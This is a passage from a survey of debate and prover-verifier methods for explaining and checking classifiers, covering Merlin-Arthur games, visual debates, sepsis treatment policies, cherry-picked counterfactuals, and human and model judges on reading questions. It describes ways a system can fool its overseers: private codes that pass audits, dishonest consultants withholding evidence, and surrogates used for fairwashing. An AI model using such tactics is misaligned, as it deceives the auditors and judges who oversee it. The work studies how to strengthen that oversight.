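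Wäldchen and colleagues also construct a case in which α drops sharply. Every image in the first class has a fixed number of lit pixels, say 20, whose brightness values add up to a fixed total. For each of these images, the second class has one with the same 20 lit pixels and many more. Merlin shows all 20 for the first class and any 21 lit pixels for the second. Arthur checks the count and the total, and is always right. But the 20 pixels appear in both classes, so they provide no information about the class. To expose this, Morgana would have to find 20 pixels with the right total in an image from the second class, which is a version of the subset sum problem, and nobody knows a generally fast method for solving it. Merlin doesn't have to search, because images in the first class have no other lit pixels.

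Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, such as those used in hiring, and that an auditor could test soundness with its own Morgana. But if the auditor's Morgana is much weaker than the company's Merlin, a code can pass the audit. For small tables of data, the auditor can avoid this problem by testing every possible selection of columns. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns out of 14, for example.

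### Tests on census records and digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated employer that accepts only men and wants to hide it. They used census records and removed "marital status" and "relationship", two columns that strongly indicate sex. They let Merlin show one column per person and applied a penalty if it was the column for sex.

Without Morgana, Merlin hid the sex column but signalled sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When training also required a soundness of at least 90%, the same penalty no longer stopped him from showing the sex column. A penalty almost three times as large made him hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the employer could no longer discriminate without revealing it.

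Six common explanation methods failed a comparable test. For each method, Wäldchen and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict sex while keeping the method's score for the sex column low. Every network was over 98% accurate, compared with 75% for a network that never saw the column, so the networks were clearly using that column. Yet none of the methods highlighted it strongly.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound itself by training Arthur to tell 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s. They used digits because small groups of pixels recur often enough in these images to estimate their precision. One feature that Merlin picked from a 4 appeared in 13 MNIST images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all of them 2s. Single features are weak evidence, since a feature with a precision of 0.9 would pass the 13-image test about a quarter of the time. But the average precision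 was above the bound in every experiment.

The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels. It was much too low when he could show only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits, and the bound depends on the digit on which he does worse. Wäldchen and colleagues take the results as evidence that κ and α cause no trouble on these images, but say that other data sets need testing.

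They also measured how much of Arthur's success came from a code, using the digits 1 to 5. Without Morgana, Arthur's errors stayed low even when Merlin could show very few pixels. The pixels alone provided less and less information about the digit, and Merlin's choice of which pixels to show supplied the rest. With Morgana present and soundness above 95%, the information from this choice fell to zero and Arthur made more errors, so some of his accuracy without Morgana had depended on the code.

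### Why the guarantee does not carry over to debate

Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample showing that debate does not offer the same guarantee, even though it also has an opponent with an interest in deception. The counterexample depends on the debate judge seeing both sides' evidence together, whereas Arthur must evaluate Morgana's feature on its own.

In their example, each case is a pair of neighbouring numbers, and the pairs alternate between two classes:

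| Class | Pairs |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| +1 | 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9 |

Merlin and Morgana each reveal one number from the pair. Every number from 2 to 8 occurs once in each class, so it provides no information about the class. For example, 3 occurs in 3–4 in one class and in 2–3 in the other.

In a debate, Merlin and Arthur can still reach the right class every time, whatever Morgana does. Merlin always reveals the smaller number. If Arthur sees two different numbers, he knows the whole pair. If he sees only one, he assumes it is the smaller. Suppose the pair is 3–4, so Merlin reveals 3. If Morgana reveals 4, Arthur knows the pair. If she also reveals 3, or reveals nothing, he assumes 3 is the smaller number and again arrives at 3–4.

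The printed example has a small flaw, because 1 and 9 each occur in only one class, so seeing either number identifies the class. Arranging the numbers 1 to 8 in a circle fixes this. The last pair becomes 8–1, Merlin reveals whichever number in the pair comes first going clockwise, and every number occurs once in each class.

If Arthur has to judge each number separately, the trick fails. He can't answer "3–4" whenever he sees a 3, because Morgana could show him the 3 from 2–3. Wäldchen and colleagues calculate that the best strategy then has completeness and soundness of two thirds each. With a κ of 2, the bound guarantees a precision of only 1/6, while the actual precision is 1/2.

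This also works in a debate where Merlin cares only about winning, because Arthur's rule still forces him to reveal the smaller number. If he revealed the 4 from 3–4, Morgana could repeat it, and Arthur would conclude that the pair was 4–5. Banning repeated numbers wouldn't help if each case also contained irrelevant features, because Morgana could reveal one of those instead. Arthur would then reach the right verdict from a record containing only a worthless number and an irrelevant feature.

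The counterexample doesn't prove that real debates rely on codes. It requires a judge that has learned how the honest debater chooses evidence. A frozen judge trained on random evidence can't learn this, but a judge trained on debates can, and some of those in the 2026 pixel study did learn from the debaters' choices. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that a similar guarantee for debate would need stronger restrictions on the judge or the data.

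They find a related gap in a design by Yu and colleagues, in which the selector gives part of the input to a friendly classifier and the rest to a hostile one. The selector must keep the hostile classifier from doing better than chance, so hiding the good evidence from the friendly one shouldn't help it. In the fish and fruit example, the selector can give the friendly classifier the only fish in an image and leave nothing for the hostile one. The hostile classifier can identify only the two crowded images.

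### From pixels to concepts

Merlin-Arthur classifiers that work with pixels have had trouble with larger images. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) let Merlin and Morgana choose among concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, they use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to score each image against a fixed list of words from picture captions. Each selector may pass 32 of these scores to Arthur. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, a different network supplies the concepts, and each selector may pass on 12.

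The table compares the pixel and concept versions of the game with an ordinary network that receives the whole image. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, COCOLogic has photographs classified by logical rules about their contents, and the two CLEVR-Hans sets contain the generated scenes. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Ordinary network | Pixels, completeness | Pixels, soundness | Concepts, completeness | Concepts, soundness |
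|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.45 | 15.27 | 96.31 | 83.32 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 76.01 | 35.06 | 99.65 | 67.04 | 99.94 |
| COCOLogic | 65.80 | 42.57 | 97.70 | 75.42 | 97.87 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.87 | 96.59 | 99.99 | 98.92 | 100.00 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.71 | 97.61 | 99.88 | 97.89 | 100.00 |

High soundness means little by itself, because an Arthur who always answers "don't know" would have a soundness of 100%. In the pixel version's result on CIFAR-100, Morgana hardly ever fooled Arthur, but he was right about only 15% of the images.

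Much of the improvement over pixels probably comes from the concepts rather than the game. A simple linear classifier using similar concepts and no selectors reached 75.42% on CIFAR-100 and 68.59% on ImageNet, where it did slightly better than the new method. The concepts are also easier to read. In the examples Turan and colleagues show, the pixel masks often covered whole objects or irrelevant background, while the concepts for one class of generated scenes matched the class's actual rule, a small cube and a small metal sphere.

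Turan and colleagues use the precision bound to motivate their method but do not measure it in their experiments. They can't determine κ or α in general, and they can't estimate precision directly because exact CLIP scores almost never recur from one image to the next.

On ImageNet, the bound would be too weak to help anyway. Turan and colleagues apply a two-class theorem by asking, for each class, whether an image belongs to it. If Arthur recognises a class from Merlin's concepts 67% of the time, the guaranteed precision is at most 0.67. But with 1,000 equally common classes, a completely uninformative feature has an average precision of about 0.998, because almost every image falls outside the class.

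### Informative evidence that is not causally important

Even a strong bound would guarantee only that Merlin's features carry information about the label. Wäldchen and colleagues say that such features need not point to causes. When they restored the two columns they had removed from the census data, Merlin avoided the sex column and mostly showed "relationship" instead. Arthur identified the person's sex 71% of the time, with high soundness. Morgana couldn't prevent this because she can expose only correlations that Merlin's choices create, and the correlation between relationship and sex already exists in the data.

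The same applies to water in photographs of boats as to bamboo in photographs of pandas. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that any feature Merlin relies on is probably either informative in the world at large or misrepresented in the data set. A person who knows enough to find Merlin's choice of feature strange can therefore take it as a sign that the data set may be biased.

Turan and colleagues tested this limit with CLEVR-Hans scenes in which an irrelevant property, such as the colour grey, accompanied one class throughout training but not in the final test. With three classes, their method's accuracy fell from 99.4% on scenes with this shortcut to 94.2% on scenes without it. The accuracy of a similar classifier with no selectors fell less, from 98.7% to 95.0%. With seven classes, their method was slightly more accurate than the other classifier in the final test (92.2% against 90.7%), but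 its accuracy was still about six points lower than on scenes with the shortcut.

The result changed when about 1% of the training scenes lacked the shortcut. With three classes, the method then scored 97.1% on the final test, compared with 94.8% for the classifier without selectors. A likely reason is that Morgana can use the shortcut to mislead Arthur only when the training scenes include exceptions to it. If grey cubes appear only with one class, Morgana has no grey cube from another class to show Arthur, so Arthur can safely treat the colour as proof.

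## Debates built to explain a classifier's output

Merlin and Arthur learn a new classifier together, but people often want to explain a classifier that is already in use. The explanation is then of the classifier's output rather than the true answer. This makes causal importance much easier to test, because an experimenter can change a pixel or an internal feature and run the network again. Two methods stage debates about existing image classifiers, but their reported scores mostly measure things other than causal importance.

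### Turning internal features into arguments

Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, treat a classifier as two parts, one that turns the image into numbers describing its features and one that turns those numbers into a class. Because the numbers vary continuously, debaters have no fixed list of features to cite. Kori, Glocker and Toni therefore learn a codebook, a limited set of typical feature patterns, and replace each feature of an image with the closest pattern. They then train a surrogate model to give the classifier's answer from these patterns, and use it to score the debate.

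In the paper's illustration, the classifier has labeled an image a cat. The defender cites the pointy ears, and the opponent replies that the fur suggests a dog. The defender then cites the eyes, and the opponent cites the forehead and nose. The real output is less tidy than this example, because the patterns the debaters cite may mean nothing to a person. To display a pattern, the method enlarges a coarse map of where it occurs and lays the map over the image.

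A player's payoff has two parts:

payoff = argument rewards + claim reward

After each exchange, the surrogate is used to measure how much of the decision is accounted for by the two features just cited. If they account for most of it, the defender gains argument reward and the opponent loses it. Otherwise, the opponent gains and the defender loses. At the end, the surrogate classifies the image using only the features cited in the debate. If its answer matches only one player's claim, that player gets the claim reward. The claim reward therefore tests whether the cited features are sufficient for the surrogate to reach that answer. The argument rewards are harder to interpret because they score features in pairs, so the defender can gain from a feature that the opponent chose.

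During training, both players first learn to support the classifier's decision, then compete for the zero-sum payoff. Training also encourages each player to concentrate on a few features and to cite different ones from its rival.

Kori, Glocker and Toni expected the two sides to end up citing different kinds of features. Masking one of the defender's features should change the surrogate's confidence but not its answer, while masking one of the opponent's should change the answer. If so, the causally important features are those cited against the decision, although most readers would look for the reasons among the defender's arguments.

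The researchers tested the method on geometric shapes, handwritten digits and animal faces, using three network designs and debates of four, six and ten steps. To check whether the players cited different features, they calculated a split ratio, the share of features that one player cited and the other did not. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.77. They took this as support for their prediction, but the evidence is weak because the training encouraged the players to differ. The ratio also doesn't show the effect of removing a feature.

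The outcomes of longer debates matched the classifier's output more often. That would probably happen even if the players cited features at random, since they would reveal more features in a longer debate.

### Agents that argue for rival classes

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) presents a successor called FAX. The defender argues for the classifier's top class and the opponent for its second-ranked class. Each class has its own codebook, and each agent cites features only from the codebook of the class it argues for.

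Each agent also has a private classifier that reacts to every feature the other side cites. If the feature lowers the agent's confidence in the top class, the agent records it as an attack, and otherwise as support. The strength of the feature is the size of the change:

strength = |confidence after the feature − confidence before it|

The agents can therefore disagree about which side a feature favours. In the paper's example, two agents discuss whether to eat at a pizzeria, and one objects that there is pineapple on the pizza. The other likes pineapple and counts it in the restaurant's favour. A feature's strength also depends on what the agents have already cited. This strength reflects only one of the many orders that a Shapley value averages over, and a different order could give a different strength.

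The debate ends when the agents agree or when new features become too similar to earlier ones. During training, each agent's reward depends on how strongly its private classifier still favours the agent's original position, not on whether it changes the other agent's position.

The "completeness" score measures accuracy on the true labels in the 2022 paper but agreement with the classifier in the 2025 paper.

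| What the score measures | Visual Debates | FAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the true labels | Completeness | Correctness |
| Agreement with the classifier | Faithfulness | Completeness |
| How often the players end in agreement | Consensus | Consensus |
| How often the opponent ends with the defender's starting verdict | – | Pro persuasion rate |

Kori and colleagues used animal faces (AFHQ) and human faces (FFHQ). They trained some classifiers on correct labels, trained others with 10% of the labels randomly switched, and left a third group untrained. The table gives their results in percent for one network design, DenseNet121. "Best heatmap" is the highest agreement among the standard comparison methods, such as LIME and GradCAM, which highlight the regions that influenced a classifier.

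| Images and labels | Classifier accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | FAX agreement | Best heatmap agreement | Consensus | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ, correct | 96 | 78 | 99 | 70 | 24 | 27 |
| AFHQ, switched | 47 | 71 | 91 | 47 | 44 | 41 |
| AFHQ, untrained | 32 | 55 | 72 | 36 | 26 | 77 |
| FFHQ, correct | 92 | 96 | 96 | 74 | 42 | 33 |
| FFHQ, switched | 61 | 91 | 100 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
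| FFHQ, untrained | 48 | 53 | 97 | 41 | 9 | 38 |

Kori and colleagues conclude that FAX is more faithful to the classifier than the heatmaps are. FAX had an advantage in the comparison because its surrogate learned to reproduce the classifier's answers, while the heatmap methods did not. Heatmaps also don't name a class, and the paper doesn't explain how their agreement figures were calculated.

### What follows if the surrogate uses different features

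The accuracy figures suggest that the surrogate is not a very good copy of the classifier. For animal faces with correct labels, the classifier was right 96% of the time, while the surrogate was right 78% of the time using all the codebook features of an image, so they must have disagreed on at least 18% of the images. For human faces with switched labels, the surrogate was 30 percentage points more accurate than the classifier, although a good copy would have repeated the classifier's mistakes. This comparison assumes that both figures use the same test labels.

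Yet when the surrogate used only the features cited in debates, it agreed with the classifier 99% and 100% of the time in these two cases. It is odd that the surrogate matched the classifier more closely when it had less information. This may be because the classifier's answer determines which agents debate, and so which codebooks the features come from. The surrogate might recover the answer from this choice, as the predictor did with the boats and islands. That would also explain the 97% agreement with an untrained network. A simple check would be to let agents for two other classes debate the same image and see whether the surrogate still gives the classifier's answer.

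A classifier and its surrogate can agree almost perfectly and still use different features. Suppose the classifier outputs x1 from the three-feature debate and the surrogate outputs x2. They agree in 90% of cases, but changing x2 always changes the surrogate's answer and never the classifier's. A debate scored by this surrogate would depend entirely on a feature the classifier doesn't use.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on "fairwashing", in which a company can deliberately build a surrogate that closely matches its model's predictions but appears fairer than the model is.

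Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025) use the game itself as the classifier, which removes the gap between a classifier and a surrogate model. In their system, OCEAN, agents cooperate to choose visual symbols until they agree on a classification. But because the agents cooperate, there is no opponent to expose a private code if they develop one.

### Persuasion rates and deletion tests

The persuasion rate comes closest of these scores to measuring decisive evidence, with the opponent's private classifier as the judge. But it records only the opponent's final verdict. To show that particular features were decisive, an experimenter would have to replace them and see whether the opponent still changed its verdict.

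The rate can also be high when the defender has not persuaded the opponent. For the untrained network on animal faces, the opponent ended with the defender's starting verdict in 77% of debates, but the two agents agreed at the end in only 26%. So in at least 51% of debates, the opponent ended with a verdict that the defender had abandoned.

Since the agents learn to disagree, Kori and colleagues interpret frequent agreement or persuasion as a sign that features meant for one class have leaked into another's codebook, rather than as a success. As they expected, both scores were higher with switched labels than with correct ones, for both network designs and both sets of faces. Persuasion was also higher for untrained networks than for correctly trained ones in three of the four comparisons, although they say it is lower for untrained networks.

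None of these scores shows whether a feature is causally important to the original classifier. A deletion test would be fairly easy to run on Visual Debates, because its codebook patterns stand for channels, the separate feature maps that a network computes from an image. An experimenter could blank the channels behind the cited features, run the rest of the original network, and compare the result with that of blanking the same number of random channels. Blanking channels may give the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, as masking an image does to the whole network, but the random channels would provide a baseline. Neither paper reports such a test.

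### Defending a treatment decision

People may also want evidence for an AI system's decisions so that they can approve or reject them. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) uses debate to train a system whose decisions are easier to defend. The system chooses doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study uses hospital records from 18,585 patients. Every four hours, the system sees 44 facts about a patient and chooses one of 25 combinations of doses.

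One policy, the baseline, learns only from medical results. For each patient, a debate compares its treatment with the one chosen by a second policy, which is still learning. Each debater argues for one treatment by revealing three of the 44 facts, and a judge sees only those six. The learning policy's reward is a weighted mixture:

reward = (1 − λ) × medical reward + λ × debate reward

The debate reward is +5 if the judge prefers the learning policy's treatment, −5 if it prefers the baseline's, and 0 if it rates them equally.

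The judge, a small network that stands in for a human doctor, learned from randomly chosen facts to prefer the treatment the clinician gave over a random alternative. The experiment therefore assumes the clinician was always right. The table shows how often the judge preferred the clinician's treatment, depending on who chose the six facts.

| Source of the six facts | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 65% |
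| Highest Shapley values for the policy's decision | About 70% |
| An agent arguing for the clinician's treatment, unopposed | Nearly 90% |
| Three from an agent trained alone, three from an adversary | 38% |
| Three from an agent trained in debate, three from an adversary | About 85% |

The agent already knew which treatment to defend, so the figure of nearly 90% doesn't show that the chosen facts reveal the right treatment. An agent arguing for the wrong treatment might have been just as persuasive. The 38% figure suggests this, because an adversary that chose only half the facts led the judge to the wrong treatment most of the time.

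The clearest benefit of training against an opponent is the gap between 38% for the agent trained alone and 85% for the agents trained in debate. The agent trained alone had to reveal all its facts before the adversary replied, while the agents trained in debate took turns with theirs. But turn order probably doesn't explain the gap, because the agent trained alone did even worse when it took turns. The agents trained in debate had apparently learned to choose facts that were harder to undermine.

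Sukovic and Radanovic present the Shapley result as evidence that a standard explanation method is less effective at supporting decisions. But Shapley values identify the facts that influenced the policy, whereas the agents look for facts that influence the judge. The result shows that the evidence most important to a decision can be much less persuasive than evidence chosen to win.

The debaters are also separate networks from the policy, so the facts they reveal may have played no part in its decision, even when they convince the judge. An experimenter could test this by changing those facts in the patient's record and checking whether the policy still prescribes the same treatment.

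The debates influence later decisions because the policy learns to choose treatments that the agents can lead this judge to prefer. Policies trained this way agreed with clinicians about as often as policies trained by a judge that saw all 44 facts. Sukovic and Radanovic infer that debate brings out the information most relevant to judging a treatment. Their result shows that six facts can provide a similar training signal, but it doesn't show that the treatment depends on those six. They also warn that the agents could learn to exploit or amplify a human judge's biases.

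### Choosing one of several valid explanations

Someone who explains a model's output without an opponent can mislead people even if every statement is true and passes a causal test. Hinns and colleagues study counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would change the output. In their example, a bank refuses Alice a loan, and Bob explains that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. That is correct, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. This second explanation changes only her gender, and Bob claims to prefer explanations with fewer changes.

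Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the provider's real ranking rule. An auditor knows only the rule that the provider states, and the provider can choose that rule after seeing the results. Suppose an applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would accept a man with an income of €28,000 (two changes) or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000 (three changes). A rule that counts changes favours the first explanation, which mentions gender. A common measure of distance favours the second, which scores 1.025 against 1.044 for the first. A provider could reasonably defend either rule.

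Hinns and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could detect this in census data. They simulated a provider who claimed to prefer few changes but avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases showed nothing wrong. In eight of the first 100, the provider had withheld a better explanation. If 8% of cases are affected, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 43% of the time.

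Average quality scores were little help in detecting concealment. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other could change only non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so it looked better by the usual standard. The program stops at the first valid explanation it finds, and chance affected the results more than the concealment did.

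### How far an opponent would help

Hinns and colleagues point out that a single better explanation is enough to expose cherry-picking, but ruling out cherry-picking may require checking every possible explanation. An opponent in a debate could exploit this asymmetry. Alice's opponent at the bank would only need to show that the model accepts an otherwise identical man, and anyone with access to the model could confirm it.

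This works only if the debate is about the explanation, so the question has to be whether the decision depends on gender or whether a better explanation exists. If the question were whether the model refused the loan, Bob's explanation and the one about gender would both support "yes", and neither side would have a reason to mention gender.

The opponent also needs to be able to query the model. Hinns and colleagues find that detection is infeasible in almost all realistic cases when an auditor sees only the explanations. Even with access, the opponent may have to try combinations of changes. For the 30-year-old applicant, the explanation that mentions gender also includes a higher income, so changing gender alone might reveal nothing. If the opponent finds no better explanation, how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

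An opponent can cherry-pick too, by citing whichever counterfactual will most alarm the judge. The record then contains two selected explanations instead of one. Alice is still better off because she learns that gender mattered, but she doesn't learn how many other changes would have got her the loan. Wäldchen and colleagues also showed, with their pairs of neighbouring numbers, that having an opponent doesn't guarantee informative evidence.

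Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators standardise the ranking rule and the search procedure for each field, and that providers disclose their random seeds. These measures would also make an opponent more useful, because a judge faced with two true explanations would know in advance which one should rank higher.

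## Choosing sentences and quotations to convince a reader

The pixels and codebook patterns that win debates about images often mean little to people, so people are not well suited as replacement judges in those debates. Sentences are easier to test because researchers can choose them to convince one model, then show them to other models and to human readers.

### Agents that each defend one answer

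Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, ran this test on multiple-choice reading exams. The judge is a model trained to answer questions about a passage. Each possible answer has its own agent, which quotes sentences from the passage to make the judge more confident in that answer, whether or not it is right. The agents can't add any arguments of their own. Trying every combination of sentences would take too long, so an agent defending answer i adds one sentence at a time:

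next sentence = the s that maximises p(i | E and s, question, answer options)

Here p is the probability the judge gives answer i, and E is the evidence chosen so far. When an agent works alone, E contains only its own sentences. In a "free-for-all", all the agents add to one pool, and each choice depends on what the pool already contains. In a "round robin", the agents compete in pairs, and each supplies half of the judge's evidence. An answer's final probability is its average over all its pairings.

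The questions came from two sets of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages and four options per question, and DREAM has dialogues and three options. Teachers wrote the wrong options to be plausible, so every agent could find some support for its answer. In a preliminary trial on another data set, agents could convince the judge only of the correct answer.

Three of the five judge models picked the answer whose wording was most similar to the passage, two by matching words (TFIDF) and one by comparing numerical representations of the words (fastText). The other two were a smaller and a larger version of BERT, a language model from 2018. When given the full RACE passages, the three word-based judges were right 30% to 33% of the time, not much better than guessing, while the BERT judges were right 65% and 69% of the time.

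Search agents tried every sentence on the judge, while learned agents were models trained to predict how the smaller BERT judge would react. Learned agents may be safer, because a judge's quirks are hard to predict and therefore hard to exploit.

### Whether people accept the same evidence

Perez and colleagues then replaced the judge with people, who saw a question, its answer options and a single sentence chosen by one agent. The table shows the percentage of the time they picked the answer the agent was defending, for 100 questions from each exam.

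| Source of the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| People | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search agent, fastText judge | 74.2 | 24.7 | 75.6 | 24.5 |
| Search agent, smaller BERT judge | 68.4 | 28.4 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Search agent, larger BERT judge | 71.0 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
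| Learned agent predicting the smaller BERT judge's probability | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

Sentences chosen to convince a model also convinced people, often about as well as sentences that other people had chosen. Agents did much better when defending the right answer than a wrong one. But on RACE, the learned agent's sentences nearly doubled the share of people who picked a given wrong answer, from 15.8% to 31.1%. Wrong answers were harder to support on DREAM, where the fastText agent's sentences made people slightly less likely to choose them.

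Evidence chosen to persuade one judge model could also persuade others. Each agent was most persuasive to the judge it had targeted, but the best learned agents persuaded the other judges more than 46% of the time on RACE, compared with 25% without evidence.

On RACE, people sided with this learned agent in 42.0% of cases and with the search agent for the same judge in 38.4%. Perez and colleagues suggest that a direct search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the judge for reasons a person wouldn't accept. The gap is small for a test of 100 questions, and the two agents did about equally well on DREAM.

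### What transfer can and cannot show

When evidence that convinces one judge also convinces very different judges, a quirk of the first judge is unlikely to be the reason, but this doesn't show that the true answer depends on the evidence. The clearest proof is that sentences supporting wrong answers also convinced people, even though no sentence in the passage makes a wrong answer right.

The overall transfer figures rise when evidence misleads the judge. They average over all four answers, so a judge that always picked the right answer would agree with the agents only 25% of the time, the same as a judge that guessed. To reach 46%, a judge must accept at least 28% of the wrong answers, even if it accepts every right one.

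Judges can also share a bias. The fastText judge answered only 30.4% of RACE questions correctly, yet sentences chosen to convince it led people to the right answer 74.2% of the time. The agent choosing them was given an answer to defend and only had to find a sentence with similar wording. Such a sentence is often relevant, but people may also be too ready to accept an answer because it sounds like the text. If they are, evidence that convinces the model this way will also convince people. The two BERT judges are even more likely to share biases, since they have similar designs and were trained on the same exams.

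### Reading only the competing sentences

Perez and colleagues also ran a free-for-all, in which people saw the sentences from all the agents together. With the best agents, people answered 73.2% of RACE questions correctly after reading an average of 3.3 sentences, compared with 82.3% after reading the full passage of about 18. On DREAM, they answered 83.8% correctly with 2.4 sentences and 93.0% with the full passage of about 12.

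These sentences were therefore nearly sufficient for human readers, but it is less clear that competition made them so. Readers scored 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM when shown the sentences most similar to the question, chosen without any agents. Several of the eight agents did worse than that, and the best agent was different on each exam. On DREAM, the agents for the larger BERT judge helped people less than those for the smaller one (75.0% against 83.8%). Perez and colleagues attribute this to the larger judge's agents being better at supporting wrong answers and worse at supporting right ones.

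Competition between agents also improved a judge's accuracy on long texts. A BERT judge trained only on short RACE passages answered 44.1% of questions about long passages correctly when given the full text, 44.7% when given random sentences, and about 50% when given sentences chosen by the best competing agents.

### Quotations with and without arguments

Later experiments used longer texts and let debaters argue as well as quote. Most used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts, mainly science fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to defend either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. Each writer produced a short argument and one to three quotations. Human judges then had 90 seconds to consult the story and any arguments or quotations provided with it.

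Judges did best when they had the quotations without the arguments. On the questions with the most plausible wrong answers, about half the total, they were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the quotations added and 71.7% with quotations and arguments added. In a survey, judges who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

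Each extra quotation also made judges 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, or 4.2 points when they saw the arguments too. That might be sensible if better answers have more support in the text, but judges might also be responding to quantity alone. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is one of several recent studies of biases in judges.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly vanished when the scoring gave judges a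 stronger reason to abstain.

A genuine quotation can be used to argue for both the right and the wrong answer. One question in the follow-up is about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased.

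The best argument against the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can show this, just as the players in the 2018 digit game could not reveal a gap. The opposing writer could only assert it, and then quote the ship's explanation that its masters want to question and examine the passengers.

### Judges who cannot read the story

Michael and colleagues found a benefit from debate on QuALITY the following year. Their judges never saw the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and fixed each debate at three rounds. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note from the AI company,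 also used verified quotations, but its debaters never saw each other's arguments.

The table shows judge accuracy in percent. The AI results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80 | 78 |
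| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Claude 2 | Claude 2, trained as a judge | 67 | – | 78 |

The ten-point lead for human debaters was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect the debates and consultancies under identical conditions. Khan and colleagues found the same lead with more judgments.

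Michael and colleagues suggest that they found a benefit when the earlier experiments did not because their debates were longer, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't look at the story. The questions were probably not the main reason, since people in Khan and colleagues' study were equally accurate whether or not they could ask any.

The studies also made different comparisons. The 2022 work tested whether arguments add anything to quotations from both sides, while the later studies compared two opposing debaters with one consultant. An opponent could help mostly by supplying quotations that a dishonest consultant would leave out, even if the arguments contribute little.

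Khan and colleagues tested this more directly, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. They conclude that the arguments mainly help the side with the wrong answer. They kept the arguments in their other experiments because people find debates easier to read with them. The stories are in the public domain, so a quotation might also have helped the judge remember a story from its training.

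### Missing and misleading quotations

The software checks only a quotation's wording, so it can verify a genuine quotation that the next paragraph contradicts. Khan and colleagues found that dishonest consultants often quoted lines that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would disprove it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and received none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

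Khan and colleagues recorded what had gone wrong in each wrong verdict by a human judge, as Michael and colleagues had. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts with each problem. A verdict could have several problems, and the two teams defined some categories slightly differently.

| Problem | Michael, consultancy | Michael, debate | Khan, consultancy | Khan, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
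| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52 | – | 74 | – |
| Side with the right answer used its evidence poorly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| Quotations could hardly show the right answer | – | – | 5 | 26 |

Adding an opponent made wrong verdicts less common, but it did more to change why evidence was missing than to fix the problem. Khan and colleagues read debates that the honest debater had lost. In many of them, the story contained a line that clearly proved the right answer or refuted the liar, but the honest debater never quoted it. Some debaters instead repeated quotations they had already used.

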